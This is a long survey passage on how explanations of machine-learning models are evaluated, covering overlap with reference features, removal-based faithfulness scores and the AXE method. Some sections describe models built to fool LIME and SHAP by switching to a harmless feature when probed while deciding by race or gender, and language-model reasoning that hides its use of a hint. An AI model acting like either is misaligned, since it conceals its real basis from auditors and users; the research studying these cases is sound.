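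Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, studied the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, which is a different kind of explanation. They used a benchmark in which people had judged whether the written reasoning produced the answer. The annotators called the reasoning unfaithful for 233 of 514 wrong answers (45%) and 107 of 789 right ones (14%).

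Angdembay and colleagues compared these judgments with an automatic metric that removes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. They calculated how often the metric ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
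| All | 0.349 |
| Right answers | 0.333 |
| Wrong answers | 0.470 |

When the model's answer was right, the metric ranked the unfaithful explanation higher about two times out of three. When the answer was wrong, the metric's performance was not detectably different from chance. The overall figure of 0.349 doesn't show this difference. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still find the answer when a step is missing, so removing the step changes little. Removing a step may have more effect when the model has built its reasoning around a fixed answer.

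Assuming that every wrong answer has unfaithful reasoning gave a score of 0.696, higher than any of the automatic metrics in the study. A metric could therefore score well on the whole benchmark just by detecting wrong answers. A language model acting as a judge scored 0.782 overall, but it too scored lower on wrong answers (0.679) than on right ones (0.830).

The annotators may have known which answers were right, and this could have influenced their judgments. Angdembay and colleagues therefore ran another test without annotators. They gave a model hints to the right answers on questions it had first answered wrongly, and kept the cases where it switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. They then compared its reasoning in these cases with its reasoning on questions it had solved unaided. The metric again tended to rank the two kinds of reasoning in the wrong order, with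 scores of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. All the answers in this test were right, so it supports the earlier result for right answers but can't confirm the one for wrong answers.

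## Whether the model uses the reference features

A correct answer does not show which features the model used. Overlap scores therefore depend on the assumption that an accurate model bases its predictions on the reference features.

An invented set of mushrooms shows how the assumption can fail. A mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, so the reference is smell. In this dataset, every foul-smelling mushroom also has dark spores, and no other mushroom does. A classifier that looks only at spore colour gets every label right. Two explainers then name one feature each for a poisonous mushroom:

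| Feature named | Does the classifier use it? | k-accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spore colour | Yes | 0 |
| Smell | No | 1 |

Leaving out wrong predictions does not help, because there are none, and neither would adding more mushrooms of the same kind. Only a foul-smelling mushroom with pale spores, or the reverse, could show that the classifier ignores smell. A grader could accept either feature, since both are correct explanations under the 2021 definition. Both explainers would then score 1, even though the second is wrong about the classifier.

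The grader needs some other reason to believe that the model uses the reference features. The strength of that reason depends on where the reference comes from.

### Data made by a known rule

Even when a researcher wrote the rule for the labels, the model may reproduce them without using that rule. The string datasets, for example, don't require a random forest to use the symbols that the grammar's repeated rule produced.

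Faber and colleagues made this objection in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which deals with graph neural networks. These networks classify sets of linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Researchers often test explainers for them by planting a small pattern of nodes in each graph and using the pattern as the reference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises what can go wrong:

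- The network may have a default answer. If every graph contains either pattern A or pattern B, it can look for B and answer "A" whenever B is missing. Pattern A then plays no part in the prediction.
- Part of a pattern may be enough to recognise it, so a faithful explanation leaves out the rest.
- An explainer that simply names the nearest nodes may score well without reflecting the network at all.
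- The network may have learned the task badly, in which case a low score says little about the explainer.

*DT+GNN* (2022) uses a graph network made of decision trees, so people can read its reasoning. In one dataset, each graph contained either a house-shaped pattern or a cycle. The network learned what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". In another dataset, it had to find the nodes in a cycle, and it did so by checking whether a node's neighbours had exactly two links. The correct explanation for a node was therefore its neighbours' neighbours, not the whole cycle.

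K-accuracy grades only positive predictions. This avoids the problem of the default answer if the classifier looks for signs of the positive class. But if the classifier looks for signs of the negative class and otherwise answers "positive", k-accuracy compares explanations with features the classifier never used.

A researcher can remove some of the ambiguity. In one of the tests from Faber and colleagues, the model predicts how far a node is from an infected one, and the reference is the path between them. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses only nodes with a single such path. This leaves one correct explanation of the label, but it doesn't prove that the network follows the path.

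Another option is to test the reference on the model. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes links from graphs and measures how well a network can still classify them. Removing the reference links lowered the score sharply, while removing links outside the reference left it unchanged, so the reference links carried the information the network needed. But on all datasets except one, removing random links lowered the score about as much as removing the reference links. One reason is that a random selection includes some reference links. The similar drop also suggests that the network needed the reference pattern to be complete or nearly complete, and the test can't measure how much each link mattered.

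### Planting a feature that the model must use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, start from a case like the mushrooms. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. The network could use the timestamp, the medical signs or both. Their solution is to make the medical signs unreliable:

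1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then be right at most r or 1 − r of the time, whichever is larger.
2. Add a mark that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a model. If its accuracy is clearly above the limit, it must be using the mark.

With r = 0.8, a model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most 80%, and would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images. With r = 0.5, the original features contain no information about the label, so an accurate model has to rely almost entirely on the mark.

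Earlier datasets with planted features lacked the first step. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and others placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both. Zhou and colleagues object to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) on similar grounds. In that benchmark, a pasted object that goes with the label should receive high attributions, although a model could rely on the scene behind it.

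The reference also has to include places where a mark is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and an explanation that highlights the empty area is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the reference every area that any of the marks could change.

They trained 100 image classifiers to tell similar birds apart, with r = 0.5 and marks such as watermarks and blurring. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs. For these classifiers, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the marked area. SHAP came closest of the five explainers, with an average of 69%, but the marked area covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP's score is only 0.48 after correcting for chance.

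They also assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Classifiers trained on these reviews were over 97% accurate. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. In these classifiers, the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

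Scores this low are hard to blame on the models. However, the guarantee covers only the marked area as a whole, since a network might recognise a watermark from one letter. Relevance mass accuracy, the score used for the images, allows for this. The guarantee also becomes looser as r increases. For a nearly perfect classifier with r = 0.8, Shapley values could give the mark anywhere from 70% to 100% of the credit, so there is no longer a single right answer.

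### Models whose computation is known

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) takes the reference from the model itself. The models in the paper are sums of terms, each depending on some of the features, so the value of a term is its contribution to the output. The reference also works for wrong predictions, because it doesn't depend on the label.

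Suppose a model computes 2a + bc, and the input is a = 3, b = 2 and c = 5. The output is 16. a contributes 6, and b and c together contribute 10. The formula does not determine how to divide the 10 between b and c, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explainer's numbers for b and c and compare the total with 10. They also adjust for differences in what each explainer's numbers mean. For example, SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so they add the average back.

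On three real tabular datasets, with two types of model each, SHAP's cosine distance from the reference was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The reference suits SHAP, though, because when no features interact, a feature's exact Shapley value is its term minus the term's average. In a separate test with 2,000 generated formulas, all five explainers did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

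The method is less informative when many features interact. An explainer that gave b 9 and c 1 would score as well as one that gave them 5 each. If all the features interacted in a single term, any explanation with the right total would score perfectly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) acknowledge in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that this would make the comparison pointless for most deep networks. They propose a second score for how closely the explainer's groups of features match the model's, which would reveal the problem but can't recover the contributions of individual features.

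*AttributionLab* (2023) also tests explainers in a fully synthetic setting, and acknowledges that the setting may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

### References built by intervention

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between a reference for the process that generated the data and a reference for the model's behaviour. They want the second kind, even if the model relies on a misleading correlation. To get it for a trained network, they remove one part of the input at a time and record the change in the output:

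contribution of a part = output for the full input − output without the part

They call references of this type SAIG, for "synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth". Their method extends an earlier one for computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network's output for a bird without wings should reflect the missing wings rather than the unfamiliarity of the image.

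Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn the birds into silhouettes, then turn each silhouette into a time series by measuring the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. For tables, they divide each feature's range into 100 steps and lower one feature by one step. The references remain valid even when the model performs poorly, which matters because the time series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63.

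This approach no longer assumes that the model is accurate, but what counts as important now depends on the choice of intervention. If a bird's wings and tail are each enough to identify it, removing only one changes nothing, so both get a contribution of zero. For tables, the intervention lowers a feature by one small step, which measures the slope of the model's output. The explainer called Gradient also measures this slope, and its similarity to the reference was 0.980, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.601 for KernelSHAP and 0.560 for LIME. The lower scores may only mean that KernelSHAP and LIME measure something different.

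On the silhouettes, LIME separated important from unimportant areas better than the other five explainers, with an AUC of 0.932, but had the lowest similarity to the reference, at 0.293. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that LIME found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

### Features that help without being linked to the label

Suppressor variables are the hardest case for deciding whether a correct explanation should include everything the model uses. A suppressor variable is a feature that has no statistical link to the label by itself but improves predictions when combined with other features. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of a photograph's background. The background may carry no information about the object, but it shows how bright the lighting is, and a model can use this to correct the object's brightness.

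In this invented version, the object is one unit brighter than the background in positive images and one unit darker in negative ones:

| Label | Background | Object | Object − background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Positive | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Negative | 3 | 2 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the background alone is useless and the object alone gives at most 75% accuracy. A model that subtracts the background from the object is always right.

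In the first row, the object's brightness is exactly average, so SHAP gives the object an attribution of 0 and the background an attribution of 1. (The version of SHAP that fills in only values that fit the features already revealed gives each 0.5.) If the reference contains only the object, SHAP's k-accuracy at k = 1 is 0, although the model needed the background to determine the label.

Clark and colleagues would count this as SHAP's mistake. They require an important feature to be associated with the label, either statistically or by construction. One argument for this requirement is that people tend to assume such an association when they hear that a feature is important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that they may act on that assumption, and changing a suppressor can change the model's output without changing the real target. For example, dimming the lights might change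 the output but would not change the object.

If an explanation should describe the model's behaviour, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose, it should include the background. A lamp behind the object could reverse the prediction, so anyone who wants to know when the model will fail needs that information. But it could mislead someone who wants to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The dispute is therefore largely about the purpose of the explanation, and a reference without suppressors is suitable only for learning what distinguishes the classes.

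The statistical criterion also needs its second clause. In one *XAI-TRIS* task, each image contains a T shape and an L shape, and the class depends on whether the program added both with the same sign or with opposite signs. Like the background in the table above, neither shape indicates the class on its own. Clark and colleagues nevertheless include both shapes in the reference because, unlike a suppressor, they together determine the label by construction.

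*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming et al., 2021) found that SHAP, LIME, Anchors and several other explainers gave importance to suppressors in a simple linear task. The paper says it is hard to estimate how much this matters in practice.

Clark and colleagues extended the test to sixteen explainers and to more complicated tasks with shapes on noisy backgrounds. In one version, each background pixel was independent. In another, they smoothed the noise, so that pixels around a shape contained information about the noise inside it. Smoothing lowered the scores in most cases. On two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the model scored higher than nearly all the explainers.

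They attribute the lower scores to suppressors. If so, the explanations may have described the models correctly, because a classifier can use nearby pixels to cancel out noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming et al., 2023) extends the criticism to measures of faithfulness, which can also treat a suppressor as important. That result is correct if the goal is to describe the model.

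### Human annotation and the heart ultrasounds

People can mark reference features that the model doesn't use. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, notes that it is not always clear whether the model used the features in a collected explanation. For example, a doctor and a network can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image.

Han and Kim measured how much this matters for networks that estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The networks output a number rather than a class, but the score is still precision, with an expert's outline of the ventricle as the reference. Han and Kim compared two networks, VideoMAE and R(2+1)D, on ultrasound videos of adults, and also tested R(2+1)D on videos of children.

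To find out whether a network used the ventricle, researchers replaced it with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound. This keeps the typical brightness but destroys the structure. They did the same to a control region of equal size and compared how much each replacement changed the network's estimate. They also replaced the part of the highlighted area outside the ventricle, in case the explainer had found something useful that the expert had not marked.

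| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap on those videos, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of overlap for predicting reliance on the ventricle | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.696 |

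For the adults, R(2+1)D's overlap was 18% higher than VideoMAE's, while its relative reliance on the ventricle was three times as high. Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the models correctly but understates the gap between them. However, the two ratios aren't really comparable. Overlap can't exceed 1, which is about six times the adult chance level, so no model could have scored twice as high as VideoMAE. The two models also had different explainers, which may account for part of the difference in overlap.

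A model can also have a higher overlap on one group while relying less on the reference features for that group. R(2+1)D had a higher overlap on children than on adults, but replacing the ventricle had a smaller relative effect on its estimates for children.

The results for individual videos are stronger evidence against overlap because they don't depend on comparing ratios. Measured by AUC, overlap was no better than guessing at identifying the videos on which VideoMAE relied heavily on the ventricle, and only moderately better than guessing for R(2+1)D. On the 62% of videos where neither replacement made a difference, VideoMAE's overlap was almost as high as its average across all videos. Random variation in the replacements is unlikely to explain these results, since two independent rounds agreed closely (reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.98).

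Incomplete outlines don't explain much either. VideoMAE used the highlighted area but not the ventricle in only 3.3% of the videos, and R(2+1)D did so in 4.8%. However, a network could get the same information from the surrounding heart muscle, or use only the position of the ventricle, and the test would wrongly suggest that it did not use the ventricle.

The result also depended on how much of the video Han and Kim altered. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of each clip's 32 frames. When the researchers replaced the ventricle in those two frames, VideoMAE's estimate changed slightly less than when they replaced the control region, which on its own would suggest that the model did not use the ventricle. But the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. When they replaced it in every frame, the estimate changed twice as much as with the control.

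## Faithfulness tests that question the model directly

Most faithfulness tests need no reference explanation. They remove the features that an explanation names, or all the others, and measure how much the prediction changes. The ultrasound researchers needed an expert's outline only to locate the ventricle they replaced, so a test that replaces whatever the explainer highlighted doesn't need one.

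### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Alongside its comparisons with human markings, the text benchmark ERASER popularised two scores of this kind. Both use the probability that the model gives to its predicted class:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the named features)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(named features alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction weakens without the named features. For sufficiency, a low score is better. A score of 0 means the named features alone give the same probability as the full input, and a high score means they give a lower one. If an explanation gives every word a weight, ERASER computes each score at five cutoffs, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%, and averages the results.

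The two scores can disagree completely about a correct explanation. Take a model that answers yes if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and ignores feature 3. All three are present in the input, so the probability of yes is 1:

| Features named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
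| 1 and 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Feature 1 is a sufficient set, so an explanation that names it is correct and gets a perfect sufficiency score. But its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for the irrelevant feature 3, because feature 2 keeps the answer at yes when feature 1 is removed. If the model needed both features 1 and 2 to answer yes, naming feature 1 would instead give a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible, and a sufficiency of 1, the worst.

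Chance matters here too. Two features picked at random from these three would average 1/3 on comprehensiveness and always get perfect sufficiency.

Sufficiency can also fall below zero. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" make a positive label more probable than the whole sentence does. They measured the sufficiency of words that people had marked, using four language models and six datasets, and tracked the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. Average sufficiency was generally positive for BERT and generally negative for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the influence of the words left out. A negative value means that the rest of the text counted against the label, not that the explanation is more than sufficient.

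### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness depends on the explanation length. The deletion curve, which Petsiuk and others introduced for images in 2018, uses the whole ranking instead:

1. Sort the features by attribution.
2. Remove them one at a time (or a few pixels at a time), starting with the highest, and run the model after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

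If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is good. For the model that needs feature 1 or feature 2, joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Ranking | Probability during deletion | Deletion area | Probability during insertion | Insertion area |
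|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

Putting the irrelevant feature first instead of second does not worsen the deletion score, and putting it second instead of first does not worsen the insertion score. Researchers usually report both scores. Kavak and Wachinger included both among the nine they used to compare 15 explainers.

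### The case for testing the model

The main argument for these tests is that they measure what the model does, while most overlap scores depend on how the data was produced. If the newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting", deleting them would lower its confidence, and an explanation that names them would rightly score well.

The tests also apply to wrong predictions, which k-accuracy leaves out. When a classifier labels a photograph of a moped "church", a grader can cover the church in the background and see whether the probability of "church" falls. The wrong label doesn't matter because the test measures the probability of whichever class the model predicted.

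Finally, these tests don't require annotations or specially generated data. For example, where LIME and SHAP gave different explanations for a mushroom, a grader could remove each explainer's top feature and compare the effects on the random forest's prediction.

### Unnatural inputs

A classifier needs some value for every feature, so a grader who removes one, such as the smell of a mushroom, has to replace it with something else. The replacement might be a black square, an average or a special token, and the resulting input may look like nothing in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing information or the strangeness of the input, and the score doesn't separate the two.

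Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how this can go wrong with brain scans. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a full scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. Blacking out parts of scans systematically shifted the classifier's predictions towards "healthy". Such a shift is called missingness bias, and Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after features are removed.

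A drift like this would distort comprehensiveness scores. Blacking out almost any part of a scan with a tumour would lower the probability of "tumour", so even a poor explanation would score well. On healthy scans, a good explanation would score badly because blacking out even the right region would change little.

There are several replies. A tester can fill the gap with something more realistic, such as pixels from elsewhere in the image or a generative model's output, or compare the effect with that of removing a control region of the same size, as in the ultrasound study. The choice of filler also doesn't always matter much. Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted words or masked them, though both methods leave broken sentences. Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with missing features so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar, which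 is possible only for someone who controls the training.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a repair called MCal that takes less computation. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that its prediction for an input with missing features matches its prediction for the full input. On medical images, texts and tables, this often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. On two of the tabular datasets, using built-in support for missing values made the bias worse.

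They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency after the correction. Sufficiency is the gap between the model's predictions for the full input and for part of it. MCal is fitted to close gaps of that kind, so the score could improve even if the explanations were no better.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and others took the idea of retraining further in 2019 with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Sarpong and Commey describe the procedure:

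1. Use the explainer to rank the features of every input.
2. Mask the top share of them, say 10%, in each input.
3. Train a new model on the masked data and measure its accuracy on masked test data.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen features, and compare the two drops in accuracy.

If the explainer found important features, masking them and retraining should reduce accuracy much more than masking random features does. A companion test, "keep and retrain", masks everything except the top features, and the new model should still be able to learn the task. Because the new model is trained on masked inputs, they are no longer unusual for it. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but it takes a lot of compute, since every point on the curve requires a full training run.

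The new model is not the one that the explainer explained. In the earlier example of invented mushrooms, a foul smell and dark spores always go together, and the classifier looks only at the spores, so an explainer that names spore colour is right. But a new classifier trained with spore colour masked will learn to use smell and get every mushroom right. Accuracy does not drop, just as it would not for a useless feature. Masking spore colour in the original classifier would have revealed the feature's importance.

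The masks can also reveal the label. Suppose an explainer always highlights the top of positive images and the bottom of negative ones. After masking, the new model can predict the class from the position of the black area, so its accuracy stays high and the explainer scores poorly. Rong and colleagues found in 2022 that this leakage strongly affects the results of such tests.

ROAR measures how much information about the label the highlighted features carry that the others don't. This is useful to know, but it is mostly a fact about the data, and the purpose of testing the model was to avoid relying on the data.

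A cruder test avoids both missing features and retraining. In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and running the explainer again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, published results show that simple gradients and Integrated Gradients pass this test and guided backpropagation fails it. Guided backpropagation did well in the pointing game, so an explainer can have a high overlap score and still fail. Passing doesn't prove much, because an explanation can change with the model and still describe it badly.

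### Raising the score directly

Anyone who can run the model can calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and can therefore search for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* using beam search, which builds a solution step by step and keeps the most promising candidates. The resulting explanations scored very well on the metrics they were built for.

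Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use LIME if a score really measures the quality of an explanation, since one could search for the best-scoring explanation instead. Someone who finds this unappealing, or considers it cheating, presumably wants something from an explanation that the score doesn't measure.

With some scores, no search is necessary. Infidelity, a score from 2019, tests the attributions themselves instead of their order. The grader removes features in various combinations, adds up the attributions of the removed features to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the attributions that minimise infidelity, and the answer depends on which combinations the grader chooses. For the model that needs feature 1 or feature 2, removing either changes nothing and removing both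 changes the output by 1:

| Attributions for features 1 and 2 | Infidelity if the grader removes 1, 2 or both equally often | Infidelity if the grader always removes both |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the Shapley values) | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The Shapley values miss the best score in the first column but tie for it in the second, although the model is the same. The choice of removals nearly determines which explainer scores best.

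Researchers sometimes deliberately tune an explainer to the score. Kavak and Wachinger describe DiffIG, which is guided by a reward trained on the same combination of insertion and deletion that its developers used to test it. The tuning seems to have helped DiffIG little. With the guidance off, it kept 96% to 99% of its best score, and most of its gain came from averaging over many paths.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia et al., 2023) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be improved dramatically without changing a model's predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. Extracts from a text, and texts with parts removed, are easy to distinguish from ordinary ones, so Hsia and colleagues could change how a model responds to these fragments alone. Few developers would do this deliberately, but two models might differ in the same way by accident,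 which makes it risky to compare these scores between models. Comparing two explainers on one model is safer, since both are scored using the same responses to fragments.

### When the tests disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues examined tests that remove pixels from images. They found that researchers calculated supposedly identical scores in different ways, which could change the results significantly, and that rankings of explainers were often statistically unreliable.

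Disagreement alone doesn't show that a test is wrong. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave opposite results for feature 1 because they measure different things, and both were calculated correctly. The disagreement becomes a problem when researchers report only one score and call it faithfulness.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. The first averages three scores, one of which measures whether the model notices that it lacks information when keywords are missing from the question. The second edits the explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation passes if the model switches to that answer when given the edited version. The two tests disagreed on 48.3% of the explanations for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and on 50.4%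 across six datasets, close to the 50% expected if coin flips replaced one of the tests.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The first test gives a score between 0 and 1, which they turned into a pass or fail with a cut-off meant to pass the top quarter of explanations. On ECQA, an average of 104 explanations per model passed only the first test and 46 passed only the second. The first test passed 58 more explanations, so at least 58 of the 150 disagreements would remain even if both tests had ranked the explanations in the same order. A different cut-off could have given a different rate of disagreement.

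The choice of test still mattered in practice. Dhaini and colleagues used the tests to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as worked examples in its prompts. On school maths problems, choosing the explanations that scored highest on the first test raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over choosing at random, while choosing by the second test made almost no difference.

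### Testing the tests

A better way to judge a faithfulness test is to try it on a model whose behaviour is already known. Comprehensiveness, for example, fails on the model with two interchangeable features.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built a larger check in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited facts inside language models, so they knew in advance which of two explanations matched what the model now relied on. Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the model then outputs that the tower is in Italy. An explanation that mentions Rome is faithful, so a good test should score it higher than an unfaithful one that mentions Paris. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, prominent metrics often failed to beat random baselines. The check assumes that the edit worked. If the model kept some trace of the original fact, the labels would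 be less certain.

Angdembay and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and others, which checked tests that alter a model's written reasoning against cases built to have a known right verdict. The tests scored below chance, so they tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion with human judgments, and the 2026 result makes annotator error a less likely explanation. Both checks concern explanations written by language models, so they don't show how well deletion or comprehensiveness works for lists of features.

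### AXE

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both reference explanations and tests that alter the input. They propose three principles for scoring an explanation:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
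- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on what the model does with inputs unlike the data.

Their criticism of references centres on linear models, for which benchmarks such as OpenXAI use the model's weights as the reference. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the reference ranks the first feature above the second whatever the input's values are. The agreement scores also stay the same if the weights change to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.99 and 0.98.

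The first complaint is fair and fits SHAP's low score in OpenXAI, but it doesn't apply to every reference. K-accuracy on the strings meets the first principle because it uses a separate reference for each input, but it fails the second because that reference doesn't depend on the classifier. A reference taken from the model's own calculations can meet both. A score that compares rankings should stay the same when changing the weights leaves the ranking the same.

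Rawal and colleagues make a point about tests that alter the input similar to the one about infidelity. The alterations determine whether the explanation from LIME, SHAP or a simple gradient scores best, so the test favours whichever explainer makes similar alterations. They also give an example in which the size of the alterations matters. A model answers yes if the first of two features is above 0, and the input has the value 2 for both. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the features that an explanation names and measures how much the output changes. Noise in the second feature never changes the output. Noise in the first changes it only if the value drops below 0, which almost never happens with a standard deviation of 0.5 but happens 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 2. With too little noise, the right and wrong explanations both score zero.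 More noise separates them but is more likely to produce unrealistic inputs.

Their alternative, AXE, uses only real inputs and the model's predictions for them:

1. Take the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring the sign.
2. Find the inputs in the dataset that are closest to this one on those features alone, for example the nearest five.
3. Let these neighbours vote, using the model's predictions for them and not their true labels.
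4. Count a success if the vote matches the model's prediction for this input. The score is the share of successes over the dataset.

In the example with two features, the neighbours on the first feature all get the answer yes, so an explanation that names it succeeds. The neighbours on the second feature get a mix of yes and no, so the vote is close to a coin flip. For one prediction by a diabetes classifier, with four features and five neighbours, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and simple gradients 0.4.

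The main experiment uses models built to deceive explainers. Each one decides about real people by race or gender alone. When an input looks like one of the artificial copies that LIME or SHAP generates, it switches to a harmless feature, called a foil. The explainer then reports the foil, and the model appears to be fair. Rawal and colleagues made ten such models from one lending dataset and two on criminal justice, and checked whether each score ranked explanations naming the protected feature above those naming a foil. Besides AXE and PGI, they tested PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features and favours small changes. Their published averages also allow a stricter check, in which the protected feature has to beat the remaining features as well:

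| Score | Protected feature beats the foils | It also beats the other features |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 models | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

This is good evidence that the trick that distorts the explainers' output can also distort the results of a test that alters the input. In a separate comparison on four standard datasets, random attributions also ranked surprisingly high on PGI and PGU.

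However, the experiment was easy for AXE, which measures how well features predict a model's decisions. If a model decides by one feature alone, that feature predicts its decisions almost perfectly. The protected feature scored at least 0.95 on AXE, while the foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

Those foil scores also show that AXE has a chance level, which depends on how often the model gives each answer. Rawal and colleagues' figure of about 0.5 for uninformative explanations holds only if the answers are evenly split. The model that answers yes if feature 1 or feature 2 is present will say yes 75% of the time if each feature is independently present in half of the inputs. For an input with both features, naming feature 1 always succeeds, but naming the irrelevant feature 3 still succeeds 90% of the time, because most groups of five random neighbours contain a majority of yes answers.

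The mushrooms with matching smell and spores are a harder case. The classifier uses only spore colour, but smell predicts its answers just as well, so AXE gives both explanations a perfect score. Changing the number of neighbours would not help, because AXE uses nothing about the model except its predictions for the dataset, and a classifier that used only smell would make the same predictions.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the three principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions. They argue that explanations should show the differences between models that reach the same predictions in different ways. The paper repeats the results for the ten deceptive models and adds no new experiment. AXE fits poorly with the second principle here, because if two models agree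 on every input in the dataset, it will score any explanation the same for both and can't give a higher score to an explainer that finds the difference.

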